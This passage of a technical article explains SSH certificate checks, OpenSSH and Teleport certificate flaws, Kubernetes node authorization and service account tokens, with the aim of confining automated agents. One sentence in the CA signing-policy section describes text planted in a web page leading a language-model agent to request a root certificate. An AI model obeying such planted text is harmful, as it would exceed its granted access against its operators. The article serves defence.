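3. It compares the CA's key with the CA keys it trusts. The signature alone proves little, since anyone can generate a key pair and sign a certificate with it.
4. It checks that the certificate has a principal that may log in to the account `deploy`.
5. It checks that this is a user certificate and that its own clock reads between 14:00 and 14:10.
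6. It reads the critical options, refuses the certificate if it doesn't recognize one of them, and compares the client's address with the permitted range.
7. It verifies that the client signed this connection's data with the private key.

If every check passes, sshd runs `deploy-web` regardless of which command the client requests, and refuses forwarding and a terminal because the certificate has no extensions. The draft standard requires nearly all of these checks but mostly leaves their order to implementers. The server must, however, verify the CA's signature before making any decision that depends on the certificate.

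At each login, sshd records the key ID, the serial number and a fingerprint of the CA's key. An administrator can therefore trace a login to run 4812 of the job, even though the job uses a different key every time. Refusals were harder to investigate until version 10.1, when sshd began recording which certificate it refused and why, according to OpenSSH's *Call for testing*.

Suppose a thief copies the private key and certificate at 14:03. For the next seven minutes, the thief can run `deploy-web` as often as they like on every server that accepts the certificate, but only from an address in the permitted range, such as that of another build machine they have taken over. As long as the command installs only approved versions, the thief can cause little more than unnecessary deployments. If the command installed a file that the client sent, seven minutes would be enough time to put hostile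 software on every web server.

At 14:11 the same login fails at step 5. The thief still has the private key, but it is useless without a new certificate. Copying the files again tomorrow would give the thief another few minutes at most. But a thief who controls the build machine itself can ask the CA for a new certificate, just as the job does.

### Sessions that outlive the certificate

sshd checks the validity times only at login. If a deployment starts at 14:08 and takes 25 minutes, it runs to the end, which is usually what the company wants. A half-finished deployment could be worse than a late one.

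This also helps a thief. An SSH client can start several sessions in turn over one connection without logging in again. A thief who connected at 14:09 could keep the connection open and run `deploy-web` again at 15:00, although the forced command would still apply. The sshd setting `UnusedConnectionTimeout` closes connections that have no open session, but a client can avoid this by keeping a session running. A time limit on `deploy-web` itself would prevent that.

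Some other access software can end connections when the certificate expires. Teleport, for example, has a `disconnect_expired_cert` setting, which is separate from its limit on idle time. With OpenSSH, an administrator who wants to remove a thief immediately has to find the connection and close it, as with an ordinary key.

### Expiry compared with revocation lists

Revoking a credential means making it useless before it expires. Miller's draft recommends that every server have a way to revoke SSH certificates, but doesn't define one. The simplest way is a list of serial numbers to refuse. OpenSSH reads such a list from a file named in its RevokedKeys setting. Since version 10.3 it has accepted several files, so a company can keep one list for all its servers and another for a single site.

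Administrators have to copy a revocation list to every server, which brings back the distribution problem that certificates were meant to solve. They will quickly notice if the file is missing or unreadable, because sshd then refuses all logins with keys. A week-old file is harder to notice because logins still work, but the server accepts certificates that the company revoked during that week.

A revocation list is hardly worth the trouble for individual certificates that last ten minutes. The company would have to notice the theft, add the serial number to the list and update 3,000 servers before 14:10. For a certificate that lasts a month, revocation is the only way to end access early.

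With short lifetimes, every server needs a reasonably accurate clock, because a server whose clock runs an hour slow will accept certificates for an hour after they expire. The CA also has to be available whenever a job starts. While it is down, nothing can deploy, including a fix for the outage, so an administrator should keep another way in for emergencies.

Expiry doesn't help if someone steals the CA's private key, because the thief can sign certificates for any principal with any dates, including certificates that never expire. The company then has to remove or revoke the CA's key on every server, so even a company that relies on expiry needs a way to do this quickly. It also needs software that enforces the revocation. In May 2026, the security team for the programming language Go announced that Go's SSH library had failed to do so. Patel (2026) explained in *Vulnerabilities in golang.org/x/crypto*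 that a client could still trust a server's certificate after the user had marked the CA that signed it as revoked.

### Two places to trust a CA

An administrator can make a server trust a CA for all its accounts with a setting in sshd_config:

```
TrustedUserCAKeys /etc/ssh/user_ca.pub
AuthorizedPrincipalsFile /etc/ssh/principals/%u
```

Only the first setting is necessary. With it alone, a certificate opens any account whose name matches one of the certificate's principals. The principal `deploy` would therefore work on every server that trusts the CA and has a `deploy` account, including the payroll server. A certificate with the principal `root` would open the root account on all of them, unless an administrator had turned off root logins.

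AuthorizedPrincipalsFile sets which principals may use an account on each server. If its value is `/etc/ssh/principals/%u`, sshd replaces `%u` with the account's name, so for the account `deploy` it reads `/etc/ssh/principals/deploy`. That file could contain `web-deploy` on the web servers and `payroll-deploy` on the payroll server. The CA would then put only `web-deploy` in the web job's certificate, so the payroll server would refuse it.

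The alternative is to trust a CA for one account by adding a line to that account's authorized_keys file:

```
cert-authority,principals="deploy" ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3... company-ca
```

The key on this line belongs to the CA. The `principals` option lists the names that the server will accept for this account. Without that option, the certificate must include the account's own name. Tokarev (2026) writes in *SplitSSHell* that this method suits companies that still manage access through authorized_keys files or are moving to certificates gradually. It also lets anyone who can write to the file make the account trust their own CA.

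Restrictions from the server and the certificate both apply. If the line includes `restrict`, for instance, a certificate with the port-forwarding extension must not turn forwarding back on. This makes `restrict` a useful precaution in case a CA leaves the default extensions in place.

### One name that the server read as two

In March 2026 Vladimir Tokarev, a researcher at the security company Cyera, reported a flaw (CVE-2026-35414) in how sshd compared names on `cert-authority` lines. Someone holding a certificate with the single principal `deploy,root` could log in as root.

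A comma has no special meaning inside a certificate. The format stores each principal along with its length, so `deploy,root` is a single eleven-character name, different from `root`. But to compare principals with the names on the line, sshd used match_list(), a function the developers had written for choosing encryption methods. When an SSH connection begins, the client and server each send a comma-separated list of methods, and match_list() splits both lists to find one they share.

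The `principals` option on the line really is a list with commas, so splitting it was correct. The mistake was to split the certificate's principal as well. For a root account whose line had `principals="root"`, the results were:

| Principal in the certificate | Old comparison | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| `root` | accept | accept |
| `deploy` | refuse | refuse |
| `deploy,root` | accept | refuse |

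sshd then ran a more general check of the certificate, which can also compare the principals with the account's name. That comparison would have caught the error, since `deploy,root` is not `root`. However, sshd deliberately skips it when the line has a `principals` option, because the names on that line need not match the account's name. The general check still covered the validity times and the certificate's role, but match_list() alone had decided whether the name was acceptable.

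Tokarev confirmed the explanation with two control tests. In one, the certificate's only principal was `deploy`, and the server refused to let it log in as root, which showed that the text after the comma was responsible. In the other, Tokarev kept the certificate with `deploy,root` but had the server trust the CA through TrustedUserCAKeys and AuthorizedPrincipalsFile. The server refused that login too, because that route correctly compares each principal as a whole, using code in the same source file as the faulty comparison.

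The flaw had been in OpenSSH since version 5.6, released in 2010. Ordinary use would not have revealed it, since legitimate certificates don't have commas in their principals. ssh-keygen can't create a principal containing a comma because it treats the comma as a separator and writes two principals. Only a CA that ran other signing software could have issued such a certificate. OpenSSH's developers released a fix in version 10.3 on 2 April 2026, five days after the flaw was reported. sshd now splits only the server's list and compares each name on it with the whole principal.

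An attack would have been hard to spot in a server's log because it would have looked like any other successful login. An administrator might have detected it from the key ID by questioning why a deploy job was logging in as root.

OpenSSH's release notes describe the flaw more narrowly than Tokarev does. According to the notes, an attack needs a line that lists more than one principal, and a certificate that joins at least two of those names with a comma. Tokarev's example has only `root` on the line. The source code supports Tokarev's description, because `match_list()` reported a match as soon as any piece of the certificate's principal equalled any name on the line. An administrator whose lines each listed one principal could have read the release notes and wrongly decided that the update wasn't urgent.

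### The dispute over severity

Security catalogues rate flaws from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates this one 8.1, or high, and Tenable (2026) lists the same rating. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35414* (2026) page lists 4.2, or medium. The history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-35414* (2026) shows that 4.2 was the original public rating. The NVD raised its figure after Tokarev asked it to reassess the flaw. Other Linux distributors' ratings are closer to Ubuntu's. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-35414* (2026) lists 5.4, and Oracle's *CVE-2026-35414* (2026) lists a provisional 4.8.

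The NVD and Ubuntu agree that an attack would be difficult, but the NVD assumes that the attacker starts with no access and gains complete control, while Ubuntu assumes some access at the start and limited harm. The NVD seems right about the harm, because someone who can log in as root controls the whole machine. Ubuntu seems right about the access, because an attacker first has to get a certificate from a CA that the company trusts, which normally takes some access. Combining Ubuntu's assumption about access with the NVD's assumption about harm gives a score of 7.5 under the standard formula.

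Such formulas don't account for how many servers have the vulnerable arrangement. Damien Miller raised this point after a worried user wrote to OpenSSH's mailing list. In a reply to the thread, *Am I affected by OpenSSH security flaw CVE-2026-35414?* (Miller, 2026), he doubted that the flaw would affect anyone. Few administrators trust a CA through authorized_keys, and fewer still list several principals there. Above all, Miller wrote, no CA should ever let an attacker choose a principal, because controlling that field is "literally the CA's most important job".

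Tokarev argues for a high rating with a scenario in which an attacker takes over a build job or deployment service that is allowed to request certificates. The attacker requests one with the principal `deploy,root`. If the CA treats the name as plain text and signs it, the attacker can log in as root on every server that has a matching line. One CA often serves many machines, so a stolen deployment credential could give control of much of the fleet.

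Both arguments leave out how the CA decides which names to sign. The flaw made no difference if the CA signed any name on request, because an attacker could just ask for `root`, or if it signed only names from a fixed list, because it would refuse `deploy,root`. It mattered only where the CA's rule was in between, for instance if it accepted any name starting with `deploy` or refused only the exact name `root`. Administrators do write rules like these, as the faulty wrapper and the sudo rules with asterisks illustrate. So Miller is probably right that few companies were exposed, though "nobody" is hard to establish from outside. The record listed no known attacks when the flaw became public.

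Updating is still worthwhile, but a server's version number doesn't always show whether it has the fix. Ubuntu added the fix to its older packages, so a patched server may report version 9.6. Amazon Linux released its fix on 26 May, nearly eight weeks after OpenSSH did. In early August, Ubuntu had not yet evaluated three of its older releases. Until an update arrives, an administrator can have the CA refuse names with commas, or move the CA's key to TrustedUserCAKeys.

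### Certificates with no principals

Version 10.3 also changed how sshd treats a certificate with no principals. Until then, such a certificate worked for any account that trusted the CA through authorized_keys. The developers intended this, and the older format description states that an empty list makes a certificate valid for any principal.

The rule was dangerous because a CA could easily issue a certificate with an empty list by mistake. If a bug in the CA's software dropped the name from a request, the resulting certificate could open every such account, though most people would expect it to open none. Since version 10.3, an empty list has matched nothing. Servers that trusted the CA through TrustedUserCAKeys were never affected.

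The change locked out some people who had relied on the old rule. Myers (2026), in *cert-authority handling in authorized_keys broken*, described using certificates without principals for years, on machines that nobody else used, so that one certificate would work for whichever account each machine had. A newer version of OpenSSH refused them all, and Myers asked the developers for a setting to restore the old behaviour. Myers could also issue new certificates that list the accounts by name, such as `ubuntu`, `ec2-user` and `root`. That is more work, but each certificate would then open only the listed accounts, and a mistake in the list would block a login instead of permitting one.

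### A user's certificate that could act as a CA

A more serious failure occurred in 2025 in Teleport, which many companies use in place of plain OpenSSH to control access to servers. The SSH format forbids chains of certificates, so a CA must sign with an ordinary key, and a server must reject any CA key that comes with its own certificate. Teleport's code accepted such keys. Picard (2026) explains in *How Two Small Bugs Led to a Critical Vulnerability* that an ordinary user could therefore use a certificate issued by Teleport to sign further certificates, which Teleport would treat as genuine.

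The Go SSH library that Teleport used also had a fault, and passed these certificates to Teleport's code as if they were CA keys. If the library had rejected them first, Teleport's mistake would have been harmless. The flaw, CVE-2025-49825, affected servers running Teleport's own SSH service, OpenSSH servers connected to Teleport, and Teleport's proxy for Git. The ratings in Teleport's advisory, which GitHub republished as *Teleport allows remote authentication bypass* (2025), work out to a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Teleport fixed the flaw by removing its special handling of certificates as authorities.

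To exploit the comma flaw, an attacker still had to get a CA to sign an unusual certificate. Here the attacker could choose the new certificate's principals, dates and options without the real CA's approval, so no signing policy could have prevented the attack.

Teleport then paid the security firm NCC Group to review the Go library. NCC Group found the code generally well structured but reported 15 problems, nine of them serious enough for a CVE number. One problem affected servers that asked for a second proof of identity after the certificate. Once the second proof succeeded, the library could discard the certificate's restrictions, including a forced command, after which the client could run anything. Another was that the library accepted signatures from hardware keys without checking that anyone had touched the key.

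Go's developers fixed these faults in May 2026, along with a separate one that let some servers skip the `source-address` check. The last fix was incomplete, and in August *GO-2026-6303* (Go Vulnerability Database, 2026) reported that the library still ignored address restrictions that a server attached to other kinds of login, such as passwords. OpenSSH doesn't use this library, so a deploy job's certificate could have been properly restricted on one server and much less restricted on another. A company that uses more than one kind of SSH server should test each limit on each kind, for example by trying to log in from a forbidden address.

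### What the CA agrees to sign

When servers check certificates correctly, the CA's signing policy is the main limit on what an agent can do. For the deploy job, the policy could be:

```
requester:       deploy job for the web application
principals:      web-deploy
lifetime:        10 minutes
force-command:   /usr/local/bin/deploy-web
source-address:  10.20.0.0/24
extensions:      none
```

The job sends the CA only its public key and proof of its identity, and the CA takes everything else from the policy. The CA doesn't need to check a requested name for commas or asterisks, because the job can't request one. This matters particularly for an agent driven by a language model, because text planted in a web page might get it to ask for a certificate for `root`. The CA would still issue one for `web-deploy` with the usual forced command.

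A CA that issues certificates to people usually has to allow some choice of account, since an administrator may need root one day and an ordinary account the next. It can let each person choose from a list of exact names and reject anything else. It should also set the maximum lifetime itself, because otherwise a thief with ten minutes of access could request a certificate that lasts ten years.

The credential most worth stealing is now the one the job uses to prove its identity. If it is a password in a file on the build machine, anyone who copies the file can get new certificates for as long as the password works, so the ten-minute certificate lifetime gives little protection. Some build services give each job a short-lived identity token instead. The CA should record every certificate it signs, including the principals, because the servers' logs show the key ID and serial number but may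 not show every principal.

Miller's draft requires CAs to confirm that each request is genuine and permitted, and to protect their private keys. It suggests keeping the key in a separate signing service or in hardware, or offline when not in use. An offline key suits certificates that last for months. A CA that signs certificates for jobs every few minutes has to be online, so hardware that won't release the key is the better protection. An intruder could still use the key to sign certificates while they controlled the CA.

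A mistake in the signing policy can affect all 3,000 servers within minutes, whereas with ordinary keys, a mistake in one authorized_keys file affects one account on one server. But the policy mistake is much easier to correct, because the administrator changes one rule and every certificate issued under the old rule expires within ten minutes.

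## Certificates that confine each Kubernetes node to its own work

Every node in a Kubernetes cluster has a certificate too. The node's kubelet, the program that starts its pods, uses the certificate to log in to the API server. The kubelet is an automated agent, and it often needs confidential data to start a pod. The API server keeps its records as objects, with a Node object for each node and a Pod object for each pod. It keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, and ordinary settings in ConfigMaps. A pod's description names the Secrets and ConfigMaps its programs need, and the kubelet fetches them.

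Until 2017, any kubelet could read every Secret in the cluster and change the record of every node and pod. In the 2017 design proposal *Scoped Kubelet API Access*, Liggitt pointed out that someone who took over one node therefore gained access to confidential data unrelated to that node's pods, and proposed limiting each kubelet to its own node's work. Kubernetes adopted the idea in version 1.7. The limit works only if the API server can identify the node behind each request, which it does from the kubelet's certificate.

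### How a node gets its certificate

Each of the X.509 certificates that Kubernetes uses has a subject, which names the holder in several parts. As Kubernetes' *Authenticating* describes, the API server takes the username from the part called the common name (CN) and the user's groups from the organization (O) entries. A node called node-a would have this subject:

```
O = system:nodes, CN = system:node:node-a
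```

The certificate contains no list of permissions. Like an SSH certificate, it is key-bound.

A new machine has no certificate yet, so it starts with a bootstrap token, a short bearer token that an administrator creates in the cluster and copies to the machine. Kubernetes' *TLS bootstrapping* sets out the rest of the process:

1. The kubelet finds that it has no certificate and connects with the token. The API server puts it in the group `system:bootstrappers`, which should be able to do little except request certificates.
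2. The kubelet generates a key pair and submits a signing request with its public key and the subject it wants.
3. A person approves the request, or the controller manager does so automatically. The controller manager is a program that does much of the cluster's routine work.
4. The controller manager signs the certificate with the CA's private key, and the kubelet downloads it.
5. Shortly before the certificate expires, the kubelet requests a new one, using the old one to log in. Operators can turn this rotation on or off.

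For these requests, the controller manager signs only subjects in the form shown above, with `system:nodes` as the only organization. Someone with a stolen bootstrap token therefore can't get an administrator's certificate this way, but may be able to get one for any node, because a new machine has no earlier identity to check the requested name against. The certificate lasts a year unless the operator sets a shorter maximum or the kubelet asks for less. The kubelet can request a lifetime as short as ten minutes, according to Kubernetes' *Certificates and Certificate Signing Requests*.

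Mandiant, Google's security firm, found in 2024 that this weakness exposed some clusters on Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's managed version of Kubernetes. Mandiant wrote on Google Cloud's blog that code running in an ordinary pod could get the node's setup data, which included the bootstrap token. The service automatically signed certificate requests made with that token. Each resulting certificate gave access to only one node's secrets, but SecurityWeek quotes Mandiant's warning that an attacker could repeat the process for every active node.

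Microsoft has since added a way for nodes to join without a fixed token. According to Microsoft's *certificate rotation* page, the kubelet falls back on a token if that fails, so the token is still worth protecting. Operators of any cluster can keep pods away from the setup data, give tokens a short life, and have a program check that a request comes from a machine they just created before approving it. Short-lived tokens cause some inconvenience. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-266*, a kubelet whose certificate has expired starts the bootstrap process again, so a machine that was off for too long will need a new token.

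### Two checks on a node's requests

The Node authorizer decides whether a node may make a particular kind of request. If the request would change something, an admission plugin called NodeRestriction then checks the change before the API server stores it.

Liggitt explained why one check wasn't enough. An authorizer sees who is asking, what they want to do and which object they name, but it can't see the contents of a change. An admission plugin can see the contents, but the API server doesn't run it for reads. (A later proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-5681*, would let authorizers attach conditions about the contents, such as that an object must belong to the node that is changing it.)

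The Node authorizer uses a graph of which objects refer to which to decide what a node can read. Kubernetes' *package node* documents that the graph links each Secret to the pods that use it, and each pod to its node. When a node requests a Secret, the authorizer looks for a path from that Secret to that node and denies the request if there is none. ConfigMaps work the same way. The node has to request a specific object, so it can't list all the Secrets in the cluster.

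For years, a node could read the descriptions of every pod in the cluster, which sometimes contain passwords that a developer typed in directly. Since the change proposed in Kubernetes' *KEP-4601* (2024) became stable in version 1.34, a kubelet can read only its own Node object and the pods on its own node.

NodeRestriction allows a kubelet to change its own Node object and the status of its own pods. The kubelet can't delete its Node object or remove the object's taints, which keep pods off a node unless the pods are configured to tolerate them.

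A cluster can lack these protections without anyone noticing:

- NodeRestriction is not among the plugins that the API server turns on by default, according to Kubernetes' documentation for version 1.36. Some distributions turn it on themselves. In Red Hat's OpenShift, administrators can't turn it off, as Tenable's *1.2.15 Ensure that the admission control plugin NodeRestriction is set* notes.
- Both checks recognize a node by the exact form of its username and group. If an operator gives all kubelets one shared name, NodeRestriction ignores them. The Node authorizer won't approve their requests, so the operator has to grant them access by some other route, which is likely to be broader (Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* describes both cases).
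- The API server consults several authorizers in turn, and a later one can allow what the Node authorizer did not. Before version 1.7, Kubernetes gave the whole `system:nodes` group a role that could read every Secret. A cluster that has kept this grant through its upgrades doesn't get the new limit on reading Secrets until someone removes it.

### Two nodes, two pods and two Secrets

Suppose the nightly job now runs as a pod called `backup` on node-a and uses a Secret called `backup-db`. A pod called `payroll` runs on node-b and uses `payroll-db`. In a current cluster with both checks turned on, someone with node-a's certificate and private key would get these results:

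| Request from node-a | Node authorizer | NodeRestriction |
|---|---|---|
| Read `backup-db` | allows | not used for reads |
| Read `payroll-db` | refuses | – |
| List every Secret | refuses | – |
| Read the description of `payroll` | refuses | – |
| Report that `backup` has finished | allows | allows |
| Report that `payroll` has failed | allows | refuses |
| Report node-a's own condition | allows | allows |
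| Change node-b's Node object | allows | refuses |
| Remove a taint from node-a | allows | refuses |
| Create a pod on node-a that uses `payroll-db` | allows | refuses |

Without NodeRestriction, the last six requests would all succeed. The final one would also defeat the Node authorizer, because the new pod would create a path in the graph from `payroll-db` to node-a. Kubelets do need to create one kind of pod record, the mirror pod, to show the API server a pod they started from a file on their own machine. NodeRestriction permits mirror pods only for the kubelet's own node and doesn't let them refer to Secrets.

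### Permissions that follow the pods

If node-b fails, Kubernetes may start a replacement for `payroll` on node-a. The API server then adds the new pod to the graph, and node-a can read `payroll-db` with the certificate it already has. After someone deletes that pod, the same request fails again. Nobody has to issue a certificate or edit a role. By contrast, the deploy job's SSH certificate contained its forced command, so changing the command meant issuing another certificate.

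Liggitt considered doing this with role-based access control (RBAC), the general Kubernetes scheme for granting permissions through roles. That would have required many roles, which the cluster would have had to keep rewriting as pods came and went. The graph gets the same result from records the cluster already keeps.

Losing permission to read a Secret doesn't erase a copy the node has already made. If an intruder was on node-a while `payroll` ran there, the company has to change the payroll database's password.

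A node's permissions depend on which pods run on it, so anyone who can influence where pods run can widen a node's access. Operators often direct pods to particular nodes with labels, which are name-value pairs attached to an object. Kubernetes' *KEP-279* gives the example of a company that runs its web server on dedicated nodes. An intruder on another node could change that node's labels so that Kubernetes runs the web server there, then use the node's certificate to read the private key for the company's website.

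NodeRestriction now stops kubelets from setting most labels that start with Kubernetes' own prefixes. It doesn't protect labels a company made up, such as `team=payroll`, so a captured node could still add one to itself. To keep sensitive pods on chosen nodes, an operator should use labels that start with `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`, which no kubelet may change if the NodeRestriction plugin is on.

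In 2025, the Kubernetes security team disclosed a flaw that let nodes get around some of these rules. NodeRestriction stopped a node from deleting its own Node object but let it edit the field that names the object's owner. Kubernetes automatically deletes objects whose owner no longer exists. A captured node could therefore name a nonexistent owner, wait for the cluster to delete its Node object, and register again with different taints or labels. The clean-up program was a confused deputy, because a node could use the program's authority to make a deletion that the node itself wasn't allowed to make. The developers had anticipated this type of attack for pods, and Kubernetes' *KEP-1314* proposed limits on the labels and owners that a node could set on them.

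Kubernetes' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2025-5187* rates the flaw 6.7 out of 10. Versions 1.31.12, 1.32.8 and 1.33.4 fixed it by stopping nodes from changing their own owner field. A normal kubelet never changes that field, so any attempt recorded in the API server's audit log is a strong sign of an intruder.

### After an intruder takes over a node

Someone with full control of node-a can read the Secrets of every pod there and the tokens those pods use to log in to the API server. No limit on the kubelet can prevent this, since the pods need that data to run. The damage depends on which pods share the node. If one of them has a token that can read every Secret in the cluster, the intruder can use that token and ignore the kubelet's limits. Kubernetes' advice on permissions is to run such powerful pods on as few nodes as possible. Operators can also keep them apart from pods that handle data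 from strangers, since those pods are easier to break into.

The intruder can also copy node-a's certificate and private key and use them from any machine that can reach the API server. The API server doesn't check revocation lists, so the certificate works until it expires, possibly a year later. The only way to invalidate it sooner is to replace the CA's key. Every other certificate from that CA then has to be replaced too, which Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* warns could interrupt the cluster. A shorter certificate lifetime helps, as long as rotation works reliably.

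Because the stolen certificate's permissions depend on which pods are assigned to node-a, an operator can still make the certificate much less useful by removing all the pods from that node. It is safer to keep the Node object and add a taint that repels pods than to delete the object. The intruder can't remove the taint, but could use the certificate to register a deleted node again without any taints, and the cluster might then assign new pods to it. The operator should also force the deletion of the old pods. Kubernetes normally waits for the kubelet to confirm that a pod has stopped, and an intruder could keep the pod and its Secrets in the graph by never confirming it. It is also sensible to block the machine's network access and delete any bootstrap token it held.

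If the operator has turned on the API server's audit log, it records requests under the node's username and marks the refused ones. Kubelets rarely request anything they aren't allowed to read, so a refused request from node-a for `payroll-db` is worth investigating. But if an intruder reads only node-a's own Secrets, the log entries will look much like the kubelet's.

### The group that no rule can restrict

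The API server's code gives unlimited access to any user in a group called `system:masters`. RBAC can't restrict these users, even if every role that mentions the group is removed. The API server also doesn't send their requests to a company's own authorization service, if it runs one. Certificates make the group more dangerous because the organization entry in a certificate fixes the holder's membership until the certificate expires. Tenable's *5.1.7 Avoid use of system:masters group* warns that the result can be an administrator's credential that nobody can revoke.

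A node can't get a `system:masters` certificate through the bootstrap process. A plugin that is on by default also rejects requests for `system:masters` made to Kubernetes' general signer for client certificates. But anyone with the CA's private key can sign such a certificate directly, and some installation tools and cloud services create one at the start. Datadog Security Labs' *kubernetes security fundamentals part 3* uses the example of Azure's service, where following the standard set-up guide gave the first user a `system:masters` certificate that lasted two years.

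Kubernetes' security checklist reserves the `system:masters` group for emergencies once the cluster is running. An operator can store one certificate for the group offline and give administrators everyday access through RBAC roles, which the operator can revoke. No automated agent should have a `system:masters` certificate or be able to read files that contain one. A coding agent on an administrator's laptop could read the certificate and key from a settings file as easily as the administrator's own tools do.

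Operators should also keep their own record of every client certificate the cluster issues. Kubernetes deletes approved requests after an hour and keeps no permanent list, so a company that discovers a leak may not know which other certificates are still valid. Operators should guard the right to approve requests as carefully as the CA's key. Someone who can both create and approve requests could get a certificate in another administrator's name, or one for a powerful group that the company created, which the block on `system:masters` doesn't cover.

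## Kubernetes service account tokens and the roles attached to them

Programs inside pods usually log in to the API server with tokens instead of certificates. Each token belongs to a service account, a cluster identity meant for a program. Every service account is in one namespace, a named division of the cluster that typically holds the objects of one team or application. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that service accounts are deliberately easy to create, so that each task can have its own.

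Suppose the company has moved its web application, and the language-model agent that looks after it, into a namespace called `shop` in the cluster. The application is a Deployment called `web`. A Deployment is an object that describes a pod and sets how many copies Kubernetes keeps running. The agent runs in its own pod under a service account called `web-agent`, and its only job in the cluster is to restart `web` when the application hangs.

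### The claims in the agent's token

The agent's token is a JSON Web Token. Decoded, with the times written as dates, the identifiers shortened and a few claims left out, it could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://cluster.example.com",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:shop:web-agent",
  "aud": ["https://kubernetes.default.svc"],
  "iat": "2026-12-01 14:00:00",
  "exp": "2027-12-01 14:00:00",
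  "jti": "c90d...",
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "shop",
    "serviceaccount": {"name": "web-agent", "uid": "a41c..."},
    "pod": {"name": "web-agent-0", "uid": "7be2..."},
    "warnafter": "2026-12-01 15:00:07"
  }
}
```

The issuer is the cluster, the subject is the agent's username, and the audience is the API server. The claims under `kubernetes.io` tie the token to the service account and to one pod. Each object has a unique identifier (`uid`), so creating another pod with the same name doesn't make an old token valid again.

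The API server looks up the agent's permissions for each request rather than reading them from the token, so an administrator can change what the agent may do without replacing the token.

The token goes through these steps:

1. Someone creates the pod. If its description doesn't name a service account, the API server assigns the one called `default` in that namespace. It also adds a volume, a piece of storage, to hold the token.
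2. The kubelet on the pod's node asks the API server for a token. The Node authorizer allows this only for pods on that node, and NodeRestriction requires the token to be bound to a pod.
3. The kubelet writes the token to a file in the directory `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount`. The agent reads the file and attaches the token to its requests.
4. The kubelet replaces the token after 80% of its stated lifetime, or after 24 hours if that is sooner. With the default settings, this happens about every 48 minutes.
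5. At each request, the API server checks the signature, issuer, audience and dates. It then checks that the service account and the pod still exist and have the same identifiers.

Many pods never need the API server. The nightly job, for instance, only has to reach the database. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false` for such pods, so that an intruder who gets into one won't find a token.

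### Older tokens that never expired

Before Kubernetes 1.22, pods got their tokens from Secrets. *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), the proposal for the current design, lists the flaws of those tokens. They had no audience, so any service that received one could use it to pose as the pod elsewhere. They also never expired, so they worked for as long as the service account existed, even after every pod that used it was gone. Anyone who could read a service account's Secret could do everything the service account could.

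In version 1.24, Kubernetes stopped automatically creating Secrets that hold long-lived service account tokens. Since version 1.29, it has disabled automatically created ones after a year without use and deleted them after another unused year. This cleanup skips Secrets that a pod still mounts or that an administrator created by hand. Administrators can still create a long-lived token for a program that can't renew its own, so searching a cluster for Secrets of type `kubernetes.io/service-account-token` is worthwhile.

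### A one-hour token that works for a year

The API server reports a lifetime of about an hour to the kubelet for the agent's token, but the token itself expires after a year. Older tokens never expired, so many programs read the token file only once, at startup, and a one-hour limit would have broken them. The API server therefore extends the tokens that pods get by default and records the intended expiry in the `warnafter` claim. Requests after that time still succeed, but the API server marks them in the audit log as using a stale token.

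The developers meant this extension of token lifetimes to ease the migration, but it is still the default. Gardener, a project for running many clusters, leaves it on too. Tenable recommends turning it off because it overrides the cluster's own settings for how long a token may last. Before doing so, an operator can use the audit log to find programs that don't reload their tokens. A developer who can't change the cluster's settings can request a different lifetime, of at least ten minutes, in the pod's description, since the extension applies only to the default request.

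Renewing a token doesn't cancel the previous one, so if the agent's pod ran for a year with the default settings, nearly 11,000 of its tokens would be valid at the end.

### When someone copies a token

A service account token is a bearer token, so anyone who copies an agent's token can use it from any machine that can reach the API server. The API server doesn't check that the request comes from the agent's pod. Binding a token to a pod only makes the token useless once the pod is gone, which protects a build job whose pod lasts five minutes much better than an agent whose pod runs for months. The 2019 proposal mentioned eventually tying tokens to keys as well, but the standard tokens in Kubernetes 1.36 still aren't tied to keys.

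A token's audience limits where it can be used. If the agent also has to log in to an internal reporting service, it should get a second token with that service as the audience, so that the service can't use the token to log in to the API server. But if the service checks only the token's signature and dates, it will accept the token even after the pod is gone. It has to query the API server to find out whether the pod still exists.

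Nobody can revoke an individual token, because the cluster keeps no record of the tokens it issues. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* suggests deleting the service account and recreating it, which gives it a new identifier and invalidates all its tokens. Deleting the pod also invalidates its token, but if a Deployment manages that pod, Kubernetes will start a replacement with a new token. An intruder who got in through a flaw in the program can then get in again.

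If audit logging is on, the log records each request's service account, pod name, unique token identifier (the `jti` claim) and source address. A request from outside the cluster under the agent's service account is a strong sign that someone has copied the token.

### Rules, roles and bindings

RBAC determines what `web-agent` may do. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes four kinds of object. A Role holds rules for one namespace. A ClusterRole holds rules that can apply in any namespace, or to objects such as nodes that aren't in a namespace. A RoleBinding applies a role's rules to one or more identities within a single namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding applies them across the cluster. A RoleBinding can also refer to a ClusterRole, but the rules then apply only in the binding's namespace. The same ClusterRole for reading Secrets can therefore expose the Secrets in one namespace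 or in all of them, depending on the binding.

Each rule lists API groups, resources and verbs. API groups are families of object types. Deployments are in the group `apps`, while pods and Secrets are in the core group, which rules write as an empty string. Resources are the object types themselves, and verbs are actions such as `get`, `list`, `create`, `patch` and `delete`. A rule can also list the names of particular objects. RBAC allows a request if there is at least one binding for which all of the following are true:

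- The binding names the requester or a group that the requester belongs to.
- The binding covers the namespace of the request.
- At least one rule in the role includes the request's API group, resource and verb, and either lists the object's name or lists no names.

A rule grants every listed verb on every listed resource, so one with the resources `pods` and `secrets` and the verbs `get` and `delete` grants four permissions, including deleting Secrets. An empty list of resource names covers every object of those types, the opposite of how OpenSSH now treats a certificate with no principals. If a script meant to limit a role to one Deployment leaves out its name, the role will apply to every Deployment in the namespace.

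Permissions add up, and no rule can deny access. An administrator can't grant access to everything except Secrets, or cancel a broad binding with a narrow one. To find out what `web-agent` can do, they have to collect every binding that applies to it, including bindings to groups it belongs to, such as the group of all service accounts in the cluster. The command `kubectl auth can-i --list` does this for one namespace at a time. Outside the namespace for the cluster's own components, a new service account can do little except look up which types of object the API offers.

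### A role for restarting one Deployment

The standard restart command, `kubectl rollout restart`, reads the Deployment and then patches it, meaning that it changes some of its fields. It writes the current time into an annotation, a note attached to the pod description. Kubernetes detects that the description has changed and gradually replaces the pods. The agent therefore needs `get` and `patch`:

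```
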